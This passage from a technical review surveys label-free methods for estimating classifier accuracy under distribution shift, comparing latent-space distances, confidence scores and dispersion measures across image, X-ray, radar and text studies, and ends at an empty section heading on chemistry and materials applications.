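Deng and Zheng compared these estimates with a method that uses no distance. It counts a prediction as correct if the classifier's highest class probability exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, its typical (root-mean-square) error on the photographs was 1.5 points, against 8.6 for the line and 3.0 for the neural network, but its error on the digits was 18.1 points. The best threshold differs between tasks, and finding it requires labels.

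The theoretical case for distance also leaves room for data sets like Caltech. Deng and Zheng cite a theorem of this form:

error on new data ≤ error on familiar data + ½d + C

Here d measures how differently classifiers of a given type can behave on the two data sets (it is not the Fréchet distance), and C is the combined error of the single classifier that does best on both. If the error on familiar data is 5%, ½d is 30% and C is 1%, the error on new data is at most 36%. It could also be as low as 5%, so a large distance does not necessarily mean low accuracy.

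A regression will also return an estimate when none makes sense. For example, it will predict a plausible accuracy for a test set that contains only classes the model wasn't trained on, even though every prediction is wrong. Deng and Zheng suggest using out-of-distribution detection to reject such data first.

### Shifts that nobody manufactured

In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) tested whether a line fitted on artificial shifts works on natural ones. They took 12 networks trained on ImageNet, fitted lines using digitally corrupted images, and then estimated accuracy on images that differed because of how people had collected them, including newly gathered photographs, video frames, sketches and artistic renditions.

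As an alternative to distance, they used the network's confidence, meaning its highest class probability. The average confidence on a data set is itself an estimate of accuracy, but usually too high because networks tend to be overconfident. The difference of confidences corrects for this by starting from the known accuracy on familiar data:

estimated accuracy = familiar accuracy − (average confidence on familiar data − average confidence on new data)

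Suppose a network is 76% accurate on familiar images with an average confidence of 82%, and its average confidence on sketches is 50%. The estimate is 76 − 32 = 44%. If the network is overconfident by the same amount on both sets, the excess cancels. Guillory and colleagues got better results by feeding the difference into a regression, as they did with the distances. The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points:

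| Method | New kinds of corruption | Natural shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Assume accuracy hasn't changed | 33 | 23 |
| Average confidence | 7.6 | 9.2 |
| Fréchet distance, with regression | 3.9 | more than 9.2 |
| Difference of confidences, with regression | 3.9 | 5.0 |

Fréchet distance tied for first place on corrupted images but did worse than plain average confidence on natural shifts. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), another distance between whole data sets, had an error of 10.0 points on natural shifts. The likely reason is that the slope of the line relating distance to accuracy depends on the kind of shift. A blurred photograph and a sketch can be equally far from the training data and still reduce the network's accuracy by very different amounts.

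Confidence can also predict accuracy poorly. ImageNet-A is a collection of unaltered photographs that its makers chose because an ImageNet classifier misclassified them, and the 12 networks lost 87 points of accuracy on it on average. Predictions of their accuracy were off by 38.9 points with the difference of confidences, 47.6 points with average confidence, and more with the distances. When Guillory and colleagues fitted the regressions on natural shifts instead, the error of the difference of confidences fell to 29.3 points, but the distances remained worse than average confidence.

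Distance did better in a later comparison, *Energy-Based Automated Model Evaluation* (Peng, Zou and colleagues, 2024), which estimated accuracy on natural shifts in two image tasks and one text task. The average errors of the Fréchet regression were 8.5, 11.1 and 17.0 points, almost the same as those of average confidence (8.6, 10.9 and 16.1). The paper's own measure, which combines all the class scores before the network converts them into probabilities, reduced the errors to 1.8, 2.2 and 5.8 points. In the text task, the rank correlation between Fréchet distance and accuracy had a magnitude of only about 0.55 even on artificial shifts, compared with 0.985 for small photographs. The close relationship that Deng and Zheng found in images may therefore not extend to language.

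### Same distance, different accuracy

Even on corrupted images, two data sets at nearly the same distance can give very different accuracies. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and tested it on corrupted versions of the test set. Two versions had Fréchet distances of 223.36 and 224.04, but the network was right on 61.06% of one and 46.99% of the other. Two versions with MMD distances of 87.63 and 88.35 had accuracies of 66.53% and 47.73%.

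In the same study, Fréchet distance had an average rank correlation with performance of 0.970 in absolute value on CIFAR-10. The two results are compatible because the test sets covered 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths. Stronger corruption increases the distance and lowers accuracy, so the two are bound to correlate over the whole range. Similarly, height correlates with reading ability among schoolchildren because both increase with age, but height is of little use for comparing two children in the same class. An operator monitoring a model has this second kind of problem, because they see one distance and need to know whether it means 61% or 47% accuracy.

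Xie and colleagues propose looking at how well the classes separate within the new data. They group the inputs by predicted class and calculate how far the centres of the groups lie from the overall centre:

dispersion score = log( Σ_c n_c × ‖μ_c − μ‖² / (C − 1) )

Here n_c is the number of inputs that the network assigns to class c, μ_c is their mean latent vector, μ is the mean of all the vectors and C is the number of classes. The score needs no reference set, so it isn't a measure of extrapolation. A linear fit to the score explained 97% of the variation in error across the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets, compared with 87% for Fréchet distance. With 200 classes of photographs, the figures were 97% and 85%. The spread of the vectors within each predicted class had almost no relation to accuracy.

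This finding bears directly on Johl's latent norm. The squared norm of a data set is the sum of three parts:

‖H‖² = n‖μ‖² + Σ_c n_c‖μ_c − μ‖² + spread within the groups

In the earlier four-point example, the squared norm of the reference vectors is 82. The position of the centre contributes 40.5, the separation of the classes 40.5 and the spread within them 1. Xie and colleagues' score uses only the separation. Johl's norm also includes the spread, which Xie and colleagues found uninformative, and the position of the centre. A norm that kept only the separation might track accuracy better, at least on corrupted images.

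The dispersion score can also miss errors because it relies on predicted classes. If a network places dogs among its cats, the groups stay well separated and the score stays high, even though every dog is misclassified. Like Johl's norm, the score grows with the number of inputs.

### Moving the vectors without changing the answers

In all these experiments, distance and accuracy could change together. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) separated them by design in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*. They used two publicly available chest X-ray networks, one trained on CheXpert and the other on MIMIC-CXR. They tested both on images from a third source for five findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs.

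Their method relies on a property of the last layer. It turns a latent vector h into scores

z = Wh + b

where W has one row per score. Adding a vector δ to h changes the scores by Wδ. If Wδ = 0, the scores stay exactly the same, and so do all the probabilities and decisions that depend on them. The vectors with this property form the null space of W. The networks have 1,024 units in the last hidden layer, so with five scores, the null space has 1,019 dimensions. The scores depend on only five.

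To find a vector in the null space, one can take any vector v and subtract the part that affects the scores:

v_null = v − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁺Wv

The ⁺ stands for the pseudoinverse, which works like an inverse even when some rows of W are redundant. Multiplying both sides by W gives Wv − Wv = 0.

The four-point example shows the effect in two dimensions. Its output layer subtracts the second coordinate from the first, so W = (1, −1). Starting from v = (1, 0), the formula gives v_null = (½, ½). Adding six times this vector to the point (4, 0) moves the point to (7, 3). The point's score is still 4, but it now lies 3.6 away from the nearest reference vector.

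Badea and colleagues took the direction in which familiar latent vectors vary most and removed the part of it that affects any of a network's 18 outputs. They added the remainder to the latent vectors of 2,000 X-rays, using three step sizes in each of the two networks. The outputs changed by at most 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error.

They then ran two monitors based on MMD. The representation monitor compared latent vectors, reduced to 64 dimensions, and the output monitor compared the scores for the five findings. Each monitor calculated the MMD between two groups of 200 images, then pooled the images and reshuffled them into two groups 999 times. It raised an alarm if fewer than about 5% of the reshuffles gave an MMD at least as large as the original. The representation monitor flagged all six interventions, and the output monitor flagged none.

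Both monitors correctly detected that the latent vectors had moved, by amounts within the range that altered images also produced, but the movement could not affect any diagnosis. Nearest-neighbour distances, Mahalanobis distances and corpus residuals can also change without affecting a model's output. For the residual, Crabbé and colleagues proved an upper limit on how much the scores can differ but no lower limit, so the scores may not differ even when the residual is large.

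Measuring distance only in the directions that affect the scores would remove the false alarms, but the distance would then depend only on the scores, which are available without any latent vectors.

Reducing the number of dimensions creates a different problem, because the monitor can miss shifts in the directions it discards. Badea and colleagues moved the vectors only in directions outside the 64 that the representation monitor kept, and it raised no alarm in six attempts. When they shifted the vectors in ways that did change the five scores, the representation monitor caught 83% of the shifts and the output monitor caught 50%.

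### Alarms on altered X-rays

Badea and colleagues also altered the X-rays, because no real scanner would move the vectors only within the null space. They used ten kinds of change, including brightness, blur, noise, rotation and a blocked-out centre, each at three strengths. Across these 30 conditions and two networks, the representation monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. On unaltered images, each monitor raised one or two false alarms in 30 tests on each network.

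In the median condition, about 87% of the squared movement caused by these changes lay in the null space, where it does not affect the five scores. The remaining 13% is about 27 times what one would expect from movement in a random direction, because only five of the 1,024 dimensions affect the scores. Altered images therefore move the vectors disproportionately in directions that affect the scores, but a distance over the whole latent space mainly measures movement that does not.

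To find out which signals predict harm, Badea and colleagues fitted a regression for each signal on nine kinds of change in one network, then used it to predict the harm from the tenth kind in the other network. The table shows each signal's prediction error divided by the error of a baseline that always predicts the average harm in the fitting data. A value below 1 means the signal predicted harm better than the baseline.

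| Signal | Brier score | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in the mean latent vector | 1.038 | 0.603 | 0.679 |
| MMD between latent vectors | 1.112 | 0.570 | 0.609 |
| Shift in the mean probabilities | 0.459 | 1.630 | 1.740 |
| MMD between probabilities | 0.850 | 0.585 | 0.748 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. F1 balances missed findings against false ones at a fixed threshold. The shift in the mean probabilities was the best predictor of a worse Brier score and the worst predictor of the other two losses.

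The reversal makes sense because AUROC depends only on how the scores rank patients. If a brighter image raises the score for fluid by the same amount in every patient, the probabilities become less accurate and the Brier score gets worse, but the ranking and the AUROC stay the same. A shift in the mean captures this kind of harm but gives little information about changes in the ranking. It also has an advantage on the Brier score because both are calculated from the same probabilities.

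MMD between latent vectors best predicted AUROC and F1, but MMD between probabilities was almost as good for AUROC and, unlike the latent distances, also helped predict the Brier score. If only one signal can be used, MMD between probabilities looks like the safer choice. The evidence for this is modest, since Badea and colleagues planned only the Brier analysis in advance. Movement within the null space, which doesn't affect the scores, also predicted the loss of AUROC slightly better than movement in the directions that do. It can't have caused the loss, but stronger alterations increased both. A distance can therefore gauge how strongly an image has been altered, as long as the alterations resemble those in the fitting data.

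The two X-ray networks had AUROCs of 0.733 and 0.714, below the researchers' own minimum of 0.75. The researchers therefore repeated the work with two networks of other designs, which reached 0.765 and 0.772. The representation monitor again flagged all six harmless interventions, and the output monitor flagged none. This time the representation monitor also missed all six shifts that changed the scores, while the output monitor caught the four larger ones. In these networks the latent distances did help to predict the Brier score, with ratios of 0.540 and 0.588, but the shift in the mean probabilities was still better at 0.404.

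### Distance as a check on confidence

Distance may be more useful for deciding when to trust confidence than for replacing it. In *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) argue that the two respond to different sources of error. Confidence is low when an input lies where familiar classes overlap. But a network can be very confident about an input unlike anything in its training data, and distance can identify such inputs.

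They start from a standard estimator, average thresholded confidence. It finds the confidence level that makes the share of familiar validation inputs below it equal to the model's known error rate. In new data, it counts every input above that level as correct. Roschewitz and Glocker add a second condition:

1. For each input, compute the average distance from its latent vector to its 25 nearest training vectors.
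2. Set a limit that 99% of the familiar validation inputs meet, separately for each class if there are enough examples.
3. Count a new input as correct only if its confidence is high enough and its distance is within the limit for its predicted class.

If 850 of 1,000 new inputs pass the confidence test and 120 of those are too far away, the estimated accuracy falls from 85% to 73%.

They tested this on 13 tasks, with 18 to 259 networks per task. The distance check reduced the error by a median of 30% across the tasks, compared with confidence alone. The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points for six of the shifts. The last column shows confidence optimal transport, an alternative method that compares the network's output probabilities with the mix of classes in the labelled source data.

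| Shift | Confidence alone | With distance check | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs to sketches (ImageNet) | 6.1 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Tissue images from other sites | 2.7 | 1.1 | 9.9 |
| Tissue slides with different staining | 6.9 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| Handwritten digits to house numbers | 49.5 | 16.0 | 15.2 |
| Photographs to paintings, cartoons and sketches | 46.0 | 26.2 | 12.6 |
| Wildlife cameras in new locations | 7.2 | 9.1 | 7.7 |

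The check made the estimate worse for the wildlife cameras because some animals were missing from the validation data, so the distance limits were poorly set. It improved the estimate for most other shifts. Mahalanobis distance also improved on confidence alone, though generally by less than nearest neighbours. Adding the check to an estimator based on how often two networks agree reduced that estimator's error by a median of 13% across the tasks.

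Part of the gain may arise because confidence usually overestimates accuracy on natural shifts and the distance check can only lower an estimate. Rejecting the same number of inputs at random would show how much of the improvement comes from choosing the right inputs to reject.

The check also assumes that the model is wrong about every distant input, which isn't true in Johl's example. When half the inputs are 2s, the digit detector is still 94.5% accurate. If all the 2s exceeded the distance limit, the estimate could be at most 50%. Roschewitz and Glocker accept this kind of error because they consider a needless audit better than false reassurance. That is reasonable for a medical model, but it means a low estimate shouldn't be read as a measurement of accuracy.

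Adding distance to confidence can make error detection worse on familiar data. *ShiftGuard* (2026) tested how well several scores identify the errors of a CIFAR-10 network with 92.92% accuracy. Confidence had an AUROC of about 0.923, distance from the class centre 0.822, and a combination of three signals 0.881. The test covered only one network, a simple distance and no shifted data, but the result fits Roschewitz and Glocker's account. Most errors on familiar images probably occur where classes overlap, which confidence already captures, so adding a weaker signal only adds noise. A distance limit that affects 1% of familiar inputs avoids most of this harm.

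### Label-free estimation in 2026

Several recent estimators work from the model's outputs. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, adjust confidence separately for each class. A network trained mostly on healthy patients tends to be overconfident when it predicts "healthy" and underconfident when it predicts a rare disease, and a single correction for all classes can't fix both. They tested the method in 6,572 settings across six tasks, and report errors 43% lower than earlier methods in real-world classification. The method can also estimate sensitivity, precision and other metrics. They agree that distance between data sets can be a good indicator, but object mainly that it requires stored validation data or an additional regression.

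Estimators of this kind depend on the model they are meant to check. In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that a shift amplifies a model's biases, which distort any estimate based on its outputs alone. They combine the model's predictions with those of a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data, and measure how closely the original model agrees with the combined predictions. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that average confidence overestimates the performance of radar detectors when conditions change, and they use a form of optimal transport instead.

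*Learning to Evaluate* (2026) builds on the regression approach. It trains an evaluator on many descriptions of shifts paired with the resulting accuracies, then adapts it to a new case with a small amount of labelled data.

All of these methods need assumptions about what has changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that estimators commonly assume that the inputs have changed but the rule linking inputs to labels has not. This assumption fails if, for example, a hospital adopts a stricter definition of pneumonia. Some of the model's answers that used to be right are now wrong, but the X-rays look the same as before. The distances and confidences therefore stay the same, and no method that uses only unlabelled images can detect the change.

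A small random sample of labels would detect a large enough change. If a model is 80% accurate, an estimate from n labelled inputs has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / n) and a mean absolute error of about 0.8 times that. About 40 labels would therefore match the 5.0-point error that Guillory and colleagues achieved on natural shifts with the difference of confidences. About 12 would match the 9.2-point error of average confidence, which the distances did not improve on. Label-free estimates are therefore most valuable where labelling even a few dozen inputs is slow or expensive, or where someone has to check many data sets at once.

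## Whether distance helps to choose between models

An operator monitoring one model compares its distances on new data with its distances on familiar data, all measured in the same latent space. Choosing between two models requires comparing distances from two different latent spaces. Johl expects suitably scaled measures to help with this choice but leaves the comparison of models to future work.

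### Putting two latent spaces on one scale

Scaling every vector to unit length removes differences in overall scale between networks, but not other differences. In the earlier four-point example, the output layer subtracts the second coordinate from the first, so adding (10, 10) to every latent vector changes no prediction. But the unfamiliar point (2, 2) becomes (12, 12), and its distance to the nearest reference vector, measured after scaling to unit length, falls from 0.77 to 0.16. Two networks that agree on every input can therefore differ more than fourfold in how far they seem to extrapolate. The Mahalanobis distance stays at 82 because the class means shift with the points. However, networks trained from different random starts also differ in ways that shifting or stretching the vectors cannot undo.

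One remedy is to divide each model's distance on the new data by its distance on validation data, as Johl does with the latent norm. But the ratio then depends on how tightly each model clusters familiar inputs. Suppose the mean distance of the new data is 0.6 in two networks, while that of the validation data is 0.1 in the first and 0.3 in the second. The ratios are 6 and 2, so the first network seems to extrapolate three times as much, although its tighter clusters may only mean that it has learned the classes better. Johl's ratio has a further problem because its denominator uses SimplEx approximations of the validation vectors. If these are 5% too short in one model and accurate in another, the first model scores about 1.05 on familiar data and the second scores 1.

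Fu, Ge and Plested (2022), in *FERM*, build a ratio from the new data alone. Their feature-space representation measure uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In its first version,

FERM = average over classes of (mean similarity within the class / mean similarity to the other classes)

For one network trained on ImageNet, the score was 1.82 on ImageNet itself, 1.61 on general photographs, 1.33 on textures, 1.22 on car models and 1.11 on aircraft models. These image collections fall in the same order when ranked by how well the network's fixed features work compared with retraining the whole network. As aircraft images gradually replaced ImageNet photographs, the score dropped clearly only once aircraft made up more than about half of the images.

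FERM can't yet be used to compare models. Fu and colleagues tested only one network, and the score needs class labels, which are usually enough to calculate accuracy directly. It may still help with new classes for which the network has no outputs. The score also depends on where the origin lies. In the four-point example, the two classes are perpendicular, so calculating the score requires dividing by zero. Adding (10, 10) to every vector makes the score 1.07 without changing the predictions.

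A second remedy replaces each distance with a percentile. *Boosting Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multiple Pre-trained Models* (2022) uses the p-value, which for a distance is

p(x) = share of familiar inputs that lie at least as far away as x

If only 2% of familiar inputs lie at least as far out as input x, then x has a p-value of 0.02 in any network. *DSDE* (2024) also converts detection scores to p-values, because their range varies between models. Both methods combine several networks' results on one input, which requires only that the networks have the same false-alarm rate. Using percentiles meets this requirement but discards how far away an input is. An input just beyond the farthest familiar one and an input ten times as far both get a p-value of zero.

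Equal false-alarm rates also don't make two flag rates comparable, because a network that distinguishes fewer inputs will flag fewer of them. In the extreme case, a network that maps every input to the same point has a distance of zero for any data set, yet it is useless as a classifier. The network that Li and colleagues trained on airplanes, cats and trucks is a milder case, since it placed dogs among the cats. A network that had learned to tell dogs from cats would flag the dogs and so rank lower in the comparison. Preferring the model with the smaller distance can therefore favor a model that misses real differences between inputs.

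The third remedy is to measure all distances in one outside network. Schreyer, Anderson and Thompson (2025), in *Generalization is not a universal guarantee*, propose a separate "supervised autoencoder" for each training set. It compresses an input to a few numbers, rebuilds the input from them, and also predicts the label. Their SAGE score combines three percentiles, each relative to the training data:

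1. the average distance to the nearest training inputs in the compressed space (100 of them for images),
2. the error in rebuilding the input,
3. the autoencoder's lack of confidence in its prediction.

The score is the cube root of the product of three percentiles, so a single percentile of zero makes the score zero. If the percentiles were independent, familiar inputs would score 0.42 on average. For handwritten digits, the average scores were 0.444 on training images, 0.441 on test images and 0.075 on images that Schreyer and colleagues had flipped, blurred or otherwise altered.

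Schreyer and colleagues used the score to filter the inputs of a different network. That network's F1 on altered digits was 0.76 without the filter and 0.90 after they removed images that scored below 0.05. Most altered images score at or near zero, so the higher figure probably describes a minority of them. The score also can't detect what the researchers call imposters, such as a 5 that looks like a 2 when flipped, and they removed these from the analysis.

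A shared encoder makes distances comparable across candidate models, but the distances no longer reflect each model's own representation of the data. A change in brightness may alter them even if it has no effect on one model and causes errors in another. A shared encoder could help to choose between a model trained on lung images and one trained on colon images, because the distances can show which training set the new data resemble.

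### Fifty networks that differ only in their starting weights

Rainey and colleagues provide the most direct test of distance as a guide to choosing a model. They trained 50 networks of the same design to recognise ten kinds of target in radar images, using the same 806 simulated images and settings. Only the random starting weights differed, so a shared encoder couldn't have distinguished between the networks.

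The researchers trained the networks on simulated images with heavy random noise added. Without the noise, the networks correctly classified only 11% to 26% of a set of real radar images. With the best noise level, which the researchers chose using these same real images, they correctly classified 73% to 92%. The familiar inputs in this experiment are therefore noisy simulated images, and clean simulated images count as unfamiliar, although they are easy to classify.

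For each network, they calculated the share of images within the nearest-neighbour threshold (inliers) and compared it with accuracy averaged over the classes. The correlations below are for k = 1.

| Test images | Number | Accuracy: lowest / mean / highest | Correlation with inlier share | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, noisy | 10,000 | 0.877 / 0.941 / 0.970 | −0.13 | 0.36 |
| Simulated, clean | 1,345 | 0.729 / 0.944 / 0.996 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
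| Real, angle close to training | 1,345 | 0.699 / 0.789 / 0.865 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Real, steeper angle | 114 | 0.105 / 0.539 / 0.956 | 0.02 | 0.90 |

Accuracy on familiar images varied by only nine percentage points between networks, but on images from steeper angles it ranged from 11% to 96%. There are few of these images, and they show only two of the ten targets, but sampling error can't explain so wide a range. A good method of choosing a network would therefore help a lot at steep angles. The inlier share didn't help, since its correlation with accuracy on these images was practically zero.

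Only the real images close to the training angle gave a significant correlation, 0.36. It was 0.30 at k = 10 and 0.33 at k = 100, so it depends little on k. With 50 networks, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.09 to 0.58. If both quantities are roughly normal, a correlation of 0.36 means that, of two random networks, the one with more inliers is more accurate about 62% of the time. Choosing the network with the most inliers out of all 50 would gain about three percentage points over a random choice, while the most accurate network was 7.6 points above the average. This helps if nothing better is available, but an operator can't know in advance whether new data will behave like the third row of the table or the fourth.

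### Network C or network D

Rainey and colleagues looked at four of the networks more closely. The next table gives the share of outliers and then the share of images classified correctly.

| Test images | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, noisy | 1.6% / 95.7% | 1.3% / 93.7% | 1.6% / 94.3% | 1.6% / 96.1% |
| Simulated, clean | 66.2% / 98.4% | 92.0% / 91.0% | 48.3% / 99.1% | 90.6% / 93.5% |
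| Real, angle close to training | 30.2% / 69.0% | 30.3% / 79.9% | 15.8% / 81.1% | 32.1% / 87.2% |
| Real, steeper angle | 87.7% / 26.3% | 88.6% / 67.5% | 81.6% / 44.7% | 95.6% / 80.7% |

Suppose a team has to choose between C and D for unlabeled real images. Near the training angle, C has half as many outliers as D but is 6 points less accurate. On the steeper images, C also has fewer outliers but is 36 points less accurate. On clean simulated images, however, C is the right choice, and the outlier shares rank all four networks correctly.

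Yet outliers are harder for both networks. Near the training angle, D correctly classifies 91.7% of its inliers and 77.8% of its outliers, compared with 82.8% and 72.3% for C. D has a larger share of outliers but is more accurate in both groups. If C had D's share of outliers and kept its own success rates, its accuracy would fall from 81.1% to 79.4%. Replacing C's success rates with D's would then add 7.8 points. The difference in outlier share changes accuracy by less than two points, so it is weak evidence of which network is better.

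Distance is therefore more useful after choosing a model than before. If the team sends all outliers to a human analyst, D classifies 913 of the 1,345 images and gets about 76 wrong, while C classifies 1,132 and gets about 195 wrong. D leaves more work for the analyst but makes far fewer mistakes. However, networks aren't always more accurate on inliers. On clean simulated images, network B classified 91.7% of its outliers correctly but only 83.2% of its inliers.

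The choice between C and D shows that distance can mislead, but not how often. Rainey and colleagues picked these four networks because they spanned the range of accuracy on some of the real images, with D at the top and A at the bottom. Across all 50 networks, those with fewer outliers tended to be slightly more accurate near the training angle. The result for the steeper images is less open to the objection that the networks were selected for their accuracy, because Rainey and colleagues did not use those images to select them.

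### Rules for combining accuracy and distance

Johl doesn't turn the advice to be cautious about high extrapolation into a rule for choosing. A team could use distance as a veto, as a tie-break, or as a trigger for collecting labels. The radar figures allow a test of each, with accuracy on noisy simulated images as the held-out score:

| Rule | Choice | Accuracy near the training angle | Accuracy at the steeper angle |
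|---|---|---|---|
| Highest held-out accuracy | D | 87.2% | 80.7% |
| Fewest outliers | C | 81.1% | 44.7% |
| Veto on many outliers, then held-out accuracy | A or C | 69.0% or 81.1% | 26.3% or 44.7% |
| Veto on low held-out accuracy, then fewest outliers | C | 81.1% | 44.7% |
| Held-out accuracy, with outliers as tie-break | A or C | 69.0% or 81.1% | 26.3% or 44.7% |
| Many outliers trigger labelling | usually D | 87.2% | 80.7% |

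A veto excludes any model whose outlier share is above a limit. D has the most outliers on both sets of real images, so any limit that excludes a model also excludes D. A limit of 31% near the training angle leaves A, B and C. Of these, A has the best held-out accuracy but performs worst on real images. A limit of 20% leaves only C.

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021) tests the opposite veto, which discards models with low accuracy on the labelled source data, and then ranks the rest by a score that needs no labels. In most cases this veto made the chosen models considerably more accurate, but they were still far from the best available. If we require at least 98% of the best held-out accuracy in the radar example, we exclude only B and then choose C based on the outlier share.

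Which network we choose depends on what counts as a tie. A and D differ by 0.4 points on 10,000 noisy images, which is about 1.5 standard errors, so we treat them as tied and choose A by outlier share. But the 10,000 images are noisy copies of 539 simulated ones. If we count them as 539 independent images, the standard error rises to about 1.3 points, all four networks tie, and we choose C.

Other label-free methods also struggle when scores are close. *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (2025) ranks domains for a given model instead of ranking models. Its rankings were fairly good when accuracies were spread out, but less reliable on product reviews, where accuracies had a standard deviation of only 1.5 points.

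The trigger works better because it uses distance only to decide when to collect labels. All four networks flag less than 2% of the familiar images and more than 15% of every unfamiliar set, so the team can set the limit anywhere between these values. When the flagged share exceeds the limit, the team labels a random sample and compares the candidates on it. If the errors of C and D are independent, about 200 labels give a 95% chance that D scores higher near the training angle, and a dozen are enough at the steeper angle. Fewer labels would be needed if C and D shared errors.

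On clean simulated images the trigger would fire even though all four networks are at least 91% accurate. Labelling those images would still be useful, because the labels would probably show that C is better than D there. The trigger can't detect a change that hurts accuracy without moving the latent vectors, so a low outlier share doesn't guarantee that the held-out ranking still holds.

Held-out accuracy picks D in this example, but that is partly luck. It also ranks A second of the four models, even though A performs worst on both sets of real images.

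### Rankings that need no target labels

Larger studies confirm that held-out accuracy is hard to beat. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2022) compared label-free scores on one million saved versions of image classifiers, trained with ten methods that use labelled source images and unlabelled target images. Accuracy on the source images was the best score on average for six of the ten methods and for two of the four groups of tasks. It did poorly on the other two groups, where a score based on the classifiers' outputs came first.

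Soft neighbourhood density was the least useful score throughout. It is high when each target vector lies close to many others, so it measures closeness within the new data rather than to the training data. It still has the weakness described earlier, because a network that crowds all its inputs into one cluster gets a high score. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, the score even appeared to fall as accuracy rose.

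Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, rank models by their class probabilities. They collected 270 classifiers for ImageNet categories, 65 for CIFAR-10 and further sets for tissue slides, drawings and wildlife photographs. Their best score treats the probabilities as a matrix P, with one row for each of n inputs and one column for each of k classes:

score = (sum of the singular values of P) / √(min(n, k) × n)

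The singular values measure how strongly the rows of P vary in different directions. With ten classes and many inputs, the score is 1 if the model is certain of every answer and uses all classes equally often. It is 0.32 if the model confidently gives the same answer every time, and 0.1 if it gives every class a probability of 10%. The score therefore penalises the collapsed network, which looks perfect when judged by distance.

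| Score | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | Tissue, drawings, wildlife | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.809 | 0.592 | 0.567 | 0.656 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 0.942 | 0.788 | 0.551 | 0.760 |
| Difference of confidences | 0.935 | 0.753 | 0.547 | 0.746 |
| Confidence optimal transport | 0.879 | 0.850 | 0.814 | 0.848 |
| Singular-value score | 0.935 | 0.858 | 0.856 | 0.883 |

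These are rank correlations with true accuracy. They are much higher than the correlations for the radar networks, but the tasks are easier in one respect, because models of different designs and sizes usually differ more than copies of one design. None of the 12 scores that Deng and colleagues tested measures distance in latent space. They note that the link between accuracy and distance from the training data is often inconsistent. Their own score becomes less reliable when some classes are much more common than others, since a good model should then predict the common classes more often.

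Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante (2026), in *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift*, consider a hospital that has to choose between six publicly available X-ray models for detecting pneumonia. Their method checks whether a model sorts the hospital's unlabelled X-rays into clean groups:

1. Split the X-rays into equal groups by the model's predicted probability of pneumonia.
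2. Label a whole group "healthy" for the moment, add labelled pneumonia cases from another hospital, and train a simple classifier to tell the two apart.
3. Measure the classifier's AUROC on held-out labelled X-rays from the other hospital.
4. Repeat with the group labelled "pneumonia" and with labelled healthy cases, and subtract the second AUROC from the first.

If the group is mostly healthy, the first classifier learns something sensible and the second does not, so the difference between them is large. If the group is mixed, the difference is near zero. The model's score is the average size of these differences over progressively more groups.

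With a small classifier trained on top of each model, the new method's ranking had a correlation of 0.943 with the true ranking for all three source hospitals' data sets, which for six models means that one pair of neighbours was swapped. Ranking by held-out source accuracy (measured as AUROC) gave correlations of 1.000, 0.943 and 0.829. The new method was more useful when labels were scarce. With only 50 held-out X-rays, it scored 0.683 against 0.605 for source accuracy on the largest data set, and 0.880 against 0.706 on the smallest. But the study covers one disease and one target hospital, and one of the six models was a general-purpose network that any reasonable method should rank last.

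Internal activations can also rank models in some settings. *NEX* (2026) scores variants of language models by which neurons become active as the model works through a problem. The average score on a small set of unlabelled problems correlated with accuracy at 0.778, more strongly than answer length or the model's own probabilities did. The variants were merged models, which combine the weights of existing ones, so a given neuron probably has a similar function in many of them. Networks trained from different random starts have no such correspondence, which may be why their latent distances are so much harder to compare.

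### How people weigh a second number

Even a good measure reported alongside accuracy helps only if people act on it. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, asked 1,224 people to predict whether speed daters would want to see their date again. Each person made 40 predictions and could revise each one after seeing a model's prediction and its confidence. They were also told that the model's accuracy was 60% or 90%. After 20 predictions, they learned that the model had been right on either 55% or 95% of them.

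In the second half, all models made identical predictions, so any difference in trust came from the numbers shown. The table gives the effect of a high value compared with a low one, in standard deviations:

| Number shown | Belief that the model is right | Switching to the model's answer | Reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.56 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Stated accuracy | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.10 (uncertain) |
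| Accuracy on the first 20 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

High confidence made people believe that a prediction was more likely to be right, but didn't make them follow it more often. They were influenced most by the model's accuracy on just 20 cases, which was also the number most affected by chance. For a model that is truly 80% accurate, accuracy measured on 20 cases has a standard error of nine percentage points.

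The experiment doesn't quite support Johl's reading that people claim to rely on confidence but follow the most accurate model. Each person saw only one model, so nobody chose between models, and higher confidence didn't raise reported trust. The participants were also laypeople making low-stakes decisions. Moreover, confidence describes a single prediction, while Johl's measures describe a whole data set. Still, people may well treat an extrapolation measure as they treated confidence, believing it without acting on it. A team can guard against this by deciding, before it sees any accuracy figures, how many outliers will require it to collect labels.

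## Limits of applicability in chemistry, environmental mapping and materials simulation

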